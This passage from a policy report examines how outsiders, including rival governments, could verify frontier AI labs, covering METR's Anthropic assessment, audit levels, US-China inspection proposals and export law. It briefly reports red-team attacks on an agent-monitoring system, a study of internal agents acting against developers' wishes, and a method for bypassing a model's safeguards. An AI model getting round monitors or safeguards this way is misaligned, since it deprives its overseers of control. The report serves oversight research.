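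| Security controls | The defences withstand an agreed attack | Where the defences are weak | Testers attack the system, and visitors see the results after repairs |
| Data hall | The number and type of chips, and their power supply | The company's total capacity and its suppliers | Visitors walk through with an escort and check a sample of serial numbers |
| Training logs | When a training run took place and how much computing it used | Much of the recipe for the model, including failed attempts | Visitors see totals and dates in a reading room, with the settings blanked out |
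| Code | A safeguard exists and the company's systems use it | How to copy the company's methods | Visitors read only the safeguard's code, on the host's computer |

A halt drill is inexpensive and reveals few of the company's secrets. Visitors would choose a running job without warning, and a member of the safety staff, rather than a senior manager, would order it to stop. The visitors would time the shutdown and watch the machines' power use fall. The drill would show that this employee can interrupt a few hours of work, but not whether the company would let the same person hold back a product worth billions of dollars.

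Past decisions are better evidence of that. Suppose a company held 20 safety reviews last year and its managers overruled the safety staff in four. The company could leave out all four if it picked five reviews to show, but visitors who drew five at random would have a 72% chance of seeing at least one of them. The visitors would need a complete list of reviews to draw from, so they should check that it includes one for every model the company released.

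Visitors can still misread the records. If safety staff have never blocked a release, they may have no power to do so, or developers may fix problems before the final review. Visitors could ask people on both sides of a few decisions which explanation is right.

Outsiders have already tested some companies' internal controls. In March 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents at work inside the company. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, run with an employee of Redwood Research. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies. A host can benefit from such a visit even if no sceptic changes their mind, because the host can fix the weaknesses, but it would not want a rival state's engineers to find them first.

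### What a data hall can and cannot show

Visitors who count the chips in a data hall can work out the most computing it could do:

total operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

A hypothetical hall with 60,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if the operator used 40% of that capacity. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, plus a fifth more for cooling, it would need about 100 megawatts. Visitors can compare that figure with the size of the power lines and cooling plant, so a host would find it hard to present a large hall as a small one.

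The company could use all those operations to train one model or to answer customers, and the racks would look the same in both cases. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations for each token, so the same hall could produce more than 900 trillion tokens in those 90 days if the chips worked as efficiently as in training.

Cabling and power use offer some clues about what the chips are computing. Fast links between all the racks suggest that the chips can work together on one large training run, and chips in such a run often pause at the same moment, which makes power use fluctuate. But the operator can use the same links for other work and can smooth out power use with dummy calculations. To find out what the chips are computing, visitors need the records of each job or an attestation from the hardware, and a host may be less willing to share either than to let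 visitors into the building.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the nearest real case, both the visitor and the host were American. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of models, mostly for analysing data.

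METR had studied internal systems before. From 16 February to 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, with a few stated exceptions, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The autumn assessment examined one company, Anthropic, in more depth. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the evidence as internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. METR could therefore place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those it sold, which an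 outsider who sees only product launches cannot do.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how those models had performed.

Two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR meets these conditions better than a paid auditor would, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to return.

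### How much faster Anthropic was moving

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

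METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace had doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance.

METR learned things from the internal evidence that it could not have learned from public benchmarks. For example, the scores of newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight because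 a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

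According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, because an explanation of how one laboratory sped up its research would help every other laboratory. The February study concerned the behaviour of AI agents, so it probably touched on fewer such secrets. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and only METR could tell which it had done.

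Unlike the foreign scientists in Wuhan, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Its readers also know where evidence is missing, but they still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. The redactions matter more because METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the withheld evidence, and other experts might have interpreted it differently.

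Visitors who learn this much must also protect it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A company that admits visitors also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

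### The August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing the dangers of its own models. In the August 2026 report, it said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

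The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

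The public sentence may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was. A visitor who tested only the model would not have found this, because the misleading part was Anthropic's description of its own research.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

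METR had been harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much more access, which is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise its host and still be welcome. But this is only one host, and it had publicly promised stronger outside assessment.

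### The dismissals at OpenAI

Visitors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company had earlier brought in METR to investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and METR published its findings in late August.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said that Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires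 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that it had dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "significant breach of trust". OpenAI did not publicly identify the information or explain what was wrong with Korbak's messages.

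The two accounts conflict over motive, but both could be right about some of the facts. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still pass on something the company wanted to keep confidential. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to tell whether that happened.

This uncertainty could make later interviews less useful. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong may give a visitor only the safest answers. Hosts could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before a visit, which subjects staff may discuss and who must approve documents, and by promising not to punish anyone who keeps to those rules. The dispute did not stop the publication of METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, although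 the testers may have finished their work earlier.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an assessment like METR's can establish. An auditor who has more access to a company's private information, and relies less on the company's word, can offer a higher level.

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats this as the best practice at the time and recommends it as the minimum for all frontier AI.

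At level 2, outside experts see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. They look at risks across the whole company, including security, models in internal use and how managers make safety decisions. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

At levels 3 and 4, auditors would examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures and rely on even fewer assumptions. Only at level 4 could they rule out serious deception by the company. The paper says neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and calls for research and pilot audits.

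The private material can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive items to a few auditors on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that no auditor may read, though the auditors would have to trust the summary.

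METR's visit had several features of level 2, since its staff saw internal data and interviewed employees about the whole research effort. But they examined a single question using Anthropic's records, and the company could refuse their requests. A rival government would want level 4, because it worries most that the host is deceiving it.

An audit also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as companies change their models, and says each finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. It recommends periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company is governed, and automatic monitoring of the company's systems between reviews. A delegation that visits once a year could do the periodic reviews but not the monitoring.

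### American and Chinese inspectors in every laboratory

An August 2026 proposal for "whole-lab inspection" would go much further than METR's visit. Inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's frontier companies. They could walk through offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but they could not change anything. They would be verifying an agreed slowdown in AI development, so this would be treaty inspection rather than a voluntary visit.

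Its supporters argue that two governments could do this without waiting for tamper-proof chips. Companies already keep detailed logs of experiments, and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search this material for suspicious work, then investigate it in person. They could check, for example, whether AI systems were starting training runs without human approval, or whether a company was training a model in a forbidden skill.

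This argument is strong for large training runs. A run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks involves many people and leaves many records, and a company would struggle to hide it from someone who could read all those records. The argument is weaker for limits on things that are harder to measure. After eleven weeks with a cooperative host, METR could only estimate how much AI was contributing to research, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. Inspectors could more easily enforce a rule about who may start a training run than one about how much AI may speed up research.

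#### Espionage

The supporters respond to the concern that inspections could expose AI companies' secrets by arguing that states can already steal them easily. Employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on Slack, foreign agencies can bribe or threaten staff, and hackers can get in through networking software or tampered hardware. On this view, inspectors would learn little that a determined government could not obtain anyway.

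But a company still benefits from keeping a secret that a rival might steal. Suppose a foreign agency has a 40% chance of stealing a training method within a year. An inspector who can read the code and question its author could learn the method in a week. The inspector would also learn which approaches failed, which could save the rival months of experiments. Companies can improve their security against theft, but this proposal would require them to keep giving inspectors access.

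If theft were that easy, each government could also use spies to check on the other and would need inspectors less. Inspection would still have one advantage, because a government can act openly on its inspectors' reports but may have to hide what it learns from spies.

Inspections could also make sabotage easier. The supporters suggest that if one country refused inspections or later withdrew permission for them, the other could slow its AI work with export controls, cyberattacks on training runs or sabotage of suppliers. Inspectors who had spent a year in a company's data centres would know where such an attack would do the most damage. This is an acute case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, and read-only access does not remove it. Anthropic would not let METR publish details that might help other developers, so it seems very unlikely to show them willingly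 to Chinese officials.

The two governments could protect more secrets by limiting what inspectors can ask. Inspectors might see which jobs used the most computing and who approved them, but not the code or the settings. This would make it easier for a company to mislabel a forbidden experiment.

#### Classified projects

Inspectors can watch only the laboratories they know about and can enter. A government that wanted to evade a slowdown could move the work to a military site, and its security agencies would resist giving foreigners access to a technology they considered decisive.

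The supporters would look for hidden projects by counting chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and chip factories are hard to hide. Inspectors could compare the makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for any missing chips.

But small errors in that count could matter. If the makers had sold ten million chips and inspectors could not account for 2% of them, 200,000 chips would be missing. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need 300 megawatts, not including cooling. A single building using that much electricity would be easy to notice, but a government could divide the chips among several military bases that already use a lot of power.

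Supporters of the proposal think that refusing inspectors entry to a known site would justify pressure, as it has with nuclear enrichment plants. But armed forces also have lawful secrets unrelated to a slowdown, and Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s shows how badly a rival can misread a refusal.

A hidden project might not need to train a model from scratch, either. If the government copied a model's weights from one of its own inspected companies, a secret team could continue training the model with far fewer chips. The inspectors at the company might see nothing wrong, because the original model would still be there.

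## Export law: when showing technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it

The American and Chinese inspectors in that proposal would need legal permission to read each other's code, and a foreign engineer invited to a company for a day might need permission too. Under American law, revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to the foreigner's own country.

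The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules for civilian technology that can also have military uses. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so before foreign visitors arrive, a company's lawyers will want to settle whether showing them the technology counts as exporting it.

### What counts as a deemed export

*Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), reproduces the legal definition of "technology". The definition covers information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, whether that information is written, spoken or seen. A description of how a company trains its models could qualify, but its staff numbers would not.

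Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company "releases" technology or source code (the instructions that programmers write and read) when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when the two exchange it in speech or writing. Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) gave demonstrations and oral briefings as examples of release, and a voluntary visit usually includes both.

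A "foreign person" is anyone who is not an American citizen or permanent resident, apart from some refugees. The term also covers organisations not incorporated in the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A Chinese citizen with an American green card is therefore not a foreign person. For everyone else, the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, so an engineer born in China who later became Canadian is treated as Canadian.

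The rules don't cover published information if anyone can obtain it and pass it on freely. They also don't cover the results of basic or applied research if the researchers are free to publish them and intend to do so. If a company decides to keep a result secret, the rules apply to that result again.

A release does not always require a licence. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, and whether releasing one requires a licence depends on the item and the country. Unlisted items usually need a licence only for certain countries, uses or recipients. Commerce names some of these recipients on its Entity List. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, in March 2025.

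### A glimpse of the racks and access to the weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely having the chance to see technology. For a release to occur, the visitor has to learn something controlled. A foreign engineer who sees rows of computers through a window learns only that the company has them, but if she reads the settings of a training run on a whiteboard, she may have received technology.

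The bureau applied similar reasoning to passwords. A host that gives a visitor a password, knowing that it will unlock controlled technology, needs the same permission as it would to hand over the technology itself. If the visitor breaks into a database without the host's knowledge, the visitor has caused the release.

Model weights are a much clearer case. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to them is probably a release of technology, because they are in effect the model itself. A visitor would learn nothing from seeing a few of the numbers on a screen, but she could learn a great deal by using tools to analyse the weights, even if she could not copy them.

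The Biden administration added model weights to the control list in January 2025, under technology, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about half of what the hypothetical data hall in the previous section could perform in 90 days. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the entry stayed in the printed regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the control on weights was also removed on 19 November 2026.

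A company that showed its weights to a Chinese expert today would therefore probably be releasing technology. It might not need a licence, provided no other entry on the list covered the weights and neither the expert's employer nor the intended use triggered a requirement. It would be rash to rely on this, because Commerce can tell a single company that it now needs a licence by sending what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

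### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this included the company's own foreign employees. AISI's staff, who had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, would also have needed a licence.

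Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* links the government's concern to an Amazon report whose significance Anthropic disputed.

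Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The order was aimed at foreigners, but the shutdown also affected the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency that was using Mythos.

On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter that let selected "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access, but the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the order after Anthropic agreed to further steps against misuse, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method more than 99% of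 the time.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the 18-day shutdown on the lack of a standard American process for judging such risks and responding proportionately. A company planning a foreign visit has the same problem, since Commerce could change the legal position after the visitors are invited but before they arrive.

### Whether a question to a model is an export

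The main legal objection to the order is that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that using software remotely was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

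The order also didn't fit its stated basis well. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner in the world. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* objects more generally that Commerce applied rules written for separate transfers of identifiable items to a service that is always available.

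The government would probably reply that rivals can use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers, as Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing those answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is less useful for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export.

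The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have called Fable 5 published software because it was so widely available. This argument is hard to reconcile with the main objection, because Anthropic has not published the model if customers never receive it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority "plausible". He has also suggested that an individual answer could be controlled technology, for instance if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This theory is stronger than treating every query as a copy of the model, but it does not fit an order that named two models and no particular answers.

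The text of the rules supports the objectors more than it supports the order as Commerce wrote it. The argument about copying is even weaker when applied to a supervised visit, because a visitor who typed 200 questions a day would take almost 14 years to collect a million answers, and the host could keep the transcripts.

No court settled the matter. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The rule of November 2026 restricts chips for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It does not cover letting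 someone question a model, so it did not resolve the matter either.

### A Chinese expert's day at an American company

Suppose a safety researcher from a university in Beijing visits an AI company in San Francisco. She is a Chinese citizen without a green card, and her university is not on the Entity List.

Her day begins with a briefing in the lobby about the company's products, its published system cards and the people who approve releases. The briefing needs no licence, because the rules don't cover published information or general descriptions that reveal no trade secrets.

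She then hears a talk on safety research. The slides are safe if they cover published papers or results that the company plans to publish. But if she asks afterwards why a monitoring method worked, and an engineer outlines the company's secret training method, the engineer may have released technology by talking.

After lunch she types her own questions into a model. Under the traditional reading of the rules, she receives answers but no technology, even if the model is unreleased. Under the reading behind the June order, the company would need a licence before letting her use the model, so a careful host would ask the Commerce Department first.

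The next session tests whether the model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. This raises a licence question on either reading, because the model's answers could contain unpublished information necessary to produce a controlled item. American law separately restricts what the company's staff may do to help anyone with biological weapons. The company could have its own cleared staff read the answers and give her only the scores, but then she would have to trust their marking. Her questions might also need an export licence from China if they contained controlled knowledge.

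Finally, an engineer shows her a safeguard's code on a screen. Even though she takes no copy, reading the code counts as a release. The company has to find out whether the control list covers that code. Code for an ordinary filter might not need a licence for China, but code for designing advanced chips very likely would.

### Technology control plans and the arms rules

Companies prepare for such visits with a technology control plan, which states in writing what information is controlled, who may see it and how staff will keep it from everyone else. For the researcher from Beijing, the plan might specify a route, a visitor's badge, slides that lawyers have approved and a login that works on only one computer. It would also name an escort with authority to stop a conversation and require a record of everything she saw.

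Commerce often makes such precautions a condition of a licence. Contractors that do classified work generally need a plan if foreigners work at their sites. A plan prevents accidental releases but does not authorise deliberate ones. It controls documents better than it controls conversations between engineers, so the briefing for the company's own staff may be its most useful part.

If the company built a model for a weapon system, it would have to follow a separate set of State Department rules, which are much stricter for Chinese nationals.

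| | Commerce rules | Arms-export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which nationality counts | The most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship the person holds or has ever held, and any current permanent residency |
| Help that reveals no controlled data | Usually free, except for help with certain weapons and military intelligence | Controlled if it helps a foreigner design, test or use a military item |
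| Licences for China | Depend on the item, its use and the recipient | The government's policy is to refuse them |

The engineer who left China and became Canadian would therefore count as Chinese under the arms rules. The policy of refusal dates from the embargo the United States imposed after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

Export controls on assistance could apply to a joint safety test. The text at CustomsMobile covers help with testing a military item, so American engineers who helped Chinese visitors test a weapon's AI could need permission even if they showed no documents. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, tells its staff to treat visual access to such technology as an export. This advice is broader than the law, which counts an inspection as an export only if it reveals technical data, but caution is sensible when the government would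 almost certainly refuse a licence.

### What a Chinese host would have to check

An American expert's visit to an AI company in Hangzhou would raise similar questions under Chinese law. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when controlled items are sent abroad and also when Chinese citizens or companies provide them to foreign organisations or individuals. A Chinese engineer could therefore export controlled technology by sharing it with a foreign visitor in Hangzhou, as an American engineer could in San Francisco. The Chinese government can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it considers the item a danger to national security.

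In October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce issued a rule on rare-earth technology that counted exhibitions, displays, testing, teaching and joint research with foreigners as exports. The rule did not concern AI, and in November the ministry suspended it for a year, but a similar definition for AI would cover almost everything that happens on a visit.

A second set of rules governs technology exports through trade, investment and technical cooperation. The government publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 it added speech synthesis, interactive AI interfaces and the personalised recommendation systems that apps use to choose what people see. A general-purpose language model does not clearly fall under any of these headings, so the company would have to ask the ministry whether explaining how it trained such a model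 requires a licence.

Chinese law can make data harder to show to foreigners than code. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires extra protection for "important data", whose loss could harm national security or the economy, and the Personal Information Protection Law of the same year restricts sending people's information abroad. China's internet regulator treats remote access from another country as an export, even if the data stays on a Chinese server. Letting an American tester keep reading user conversations after flying home could therefore trigger a security review. The regulator eased the rules in 2024, and companies now have to treat data as important only if the authorities have told them or publicly announced that it is.

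The Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without approval. CAISI is neither, but it belongs to the same department as the bureau that enforces American export controls. A Chinese company that has evaded those controls, or fears being accused of it, would have good reason to ask whether the bureau might see CAISI's notes.

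State secrets are harder to identify in advance. China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also requires official bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. An AI company that works for the armed forces or a ministry may hold both kinds. Its managers might not know, for example, whether they may tell a visitor which ministry uses a particular model. The secrecy authorities can decide doubtful cases, but perhaps not in time for a visit.

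The visitors would take a personal risk too. Since July 2023, China's revised Counter-Espionage Law has covered attempts to obtain documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of Astellas, a Japanese drug company, to three and a half years for espionage, and the authorities gave few details of what he had done. A safety evaluator's job is to ask probing questions about weaknesses, so she would want to know what she can legally ask.

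American law also punishes visitors who steal trade secrets for a foreign government, but a visitor who sees only what an authorised host chooses to show her has not stolen anything. In China, a company's invitation might not protect her if officials later decided the company should not have shown her the material.

### Legal routes for governments that want a visit

The two governments could begin with subjects that need no American licence, such as published research and shared methods of testing. Commerce Department rules also exempt some technology that companies release while writing a standard they intend to publish, including procedures for checking that products meet it. The exemption covers technology that is not on the department's control list and a few other categories. A joint working group on test methods could probably use it, but not to discuss most controlled information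 about weapons.

For anything more sensitive, an American host can ask Commerce for an advisory opinion on whether it needs a licence. The host most needs to know whether the export rules apply to an item at all, but nobody may rely on the opinion as a ruling that they do. A licence for named visitors, a named model and a set list of activities would be safer. The letter of 26 June is a useful precedent because it exempted chosen organisations and their foreign staff while the wider restriction remained.

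American export rules already contain an exception for technology that inspectors from the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons need for their work. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for AI visits that both governments approve. Companies would not have to submit a separate application for each visitor, but officials would have to define the exception narrowly enough that it did not become an easy way to obtain code.

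China's Export Control Law requires the government to answer promptly when a company asks whether an item is controlled. The Ministry of Commerce, the internet regulator and the secrecy authorities could approve one list of what the visitors will see. Beijing could also promise in writing not to treat questions on the agreed subjects as espionage, and Washington could give Chinese visitors an equivalent promise. The visitors would still need to know who decides whether a question falls within those subjects.

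Moving the meeting to a neutral country would not avoid these laws. Under American rules, showing controlled American technology to a Chinese citizen in Singapore counts as re-exporting it to China. Since November 2026, sending advanced chips to Singapore has generally required a licence unless the recipient belongs to an American company. A small test on chips already there would be easier, because the new limit on selling computing power to Chinese companies begins at the equivalent of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than most tests need.

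Legal permission would not guarantee a visit, however. Anthropic left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 without citing any export rule, and American national laboratories have their own bans on some foreign visitors.

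## Foreign visitors and espionage fears at US national laboratories

In 1999 and again in 2025, Congress shut scientists from China, Russia and other listed countries out of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The first ban followed a spy scandal in which the main suspect was an American employee. A host can therefore lose even a useful visiting programme because of something no visitor did.

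### How the laboratories received foreign scientists

After the Cold War, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Livermore in California did more unclassified research, on subjects from medicine to the climate, and invited foreign scientists to join in. Foreigners made about 7,000 visits to the three laboratories in 1996, according to GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997), an audit that a House committee had ordered. Some visits lasted a day and others two years.

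Each laboratory had three kinds of area. Anyone could enter the open areas, such as cafeterias and museums. Controlled areas held valuable equipment and information that was sensitive but not secret, and most foreign visitors worked there. Classified work took place in security areas, behind guards and gates. Only 5 to 10% of foreign visitors entered these, usually for a short time, and an escort had to stay with them.

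Every visitor wore a distinctive badge and had a host, a laboratory employee responsible for what the visitor did. But hosts did not have to stay with visitors in the controlled areas. Los Alamos even let visitors work there alone at night, to preserve what one official called an open "campus atmosphere".

The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, could also ask agencies such as the CIA and the FBI to search their files for information on visitors from "sensitive" countries, including China, Russia and Iran. If a search turned up something worrying, the laboratory might tighten the escort rules, shorten the visit or drop a subject from the discussion, but the visitor was rarely kept out. A laboratory that skipped the check lost the chance to take these precautions.

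### The 1997 audit

The auditors found that the laboratories had skipped most of the checks.

| Laboratory | Share checked | Background checks | Visits from sensitive countries, 1994–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 44% | 700 | 1,602 |
| Los Alamos | 5% | 139 | 2,714 |
| Sandia | 5% | 53 | 1,156 |
| All three | 16% | 892 | 5,472 |

Government Executive (1997) reported that the checks covered 199 of 1,464 visitors from China and 451 of 2,237 from Russia. Los Alamos and Sandia had obtained a partial exemption in 1994 because the paperwork was expensive and delays had forced them to cancel some visits.

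About 4% of the completed checks found something worrying. At the same rate, checks on the remaining visits would have flagged about 180 more. This estimate is rough because the laboratories did not choose at random whom to check. The auditors identified 13 unchecked visitors with suspected links to foreign intelligence services. They could not confirm that any of the 13 had compromised American security, but the CIA had refused to show them its data on visitors.

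The laboratories also had trouble deciding which subjects were sensitive. They had reported 72 visits on such subjects, but the auditors examined 167 others and found many that also seemed to involve sensitive subjects, such as Russian work on detecting secret nuclear tests. Laboratory managers replied that the department's list was vague and out of date. It included a type of fusion research that scientists around the world were already publishing.

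Some of the lapses were due to carelessness. At one laboratory, staff left six boxes marked "sensitive material" in a hallway that foreign visitors used. In a test at another site, a security team without badges carried off a complete computer system, and an employee who saw them did not object. Los Alamos received 2,811 foreign visits in 1996 and had the equivalent of about one full-time counterintelligence employee.

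The department accepted the recommendations, though it thought the auditors overrated background checks. GAO described the same weaknesses in testimony to Congress in October 1998.

### The Cox Report, Wen Ho Lee and the moratorium

In May 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox published an unclassified version of its report on China's acquisition of American technology. The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the advanced W-88, and used scientific exchanges to collect secrets.

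American intelligence agencies had published a more cautious assessment a month before the Cox Report. They agreed that China had obtained warhead secrets by espionage and that these had probably sped up its weapons programme. But Chinese scientists had also learned from publications, conferences, contacts with foreign colleagues and their own research, and the agencies could not determine how much each had contributed. Scholars at Stanford University later criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions.

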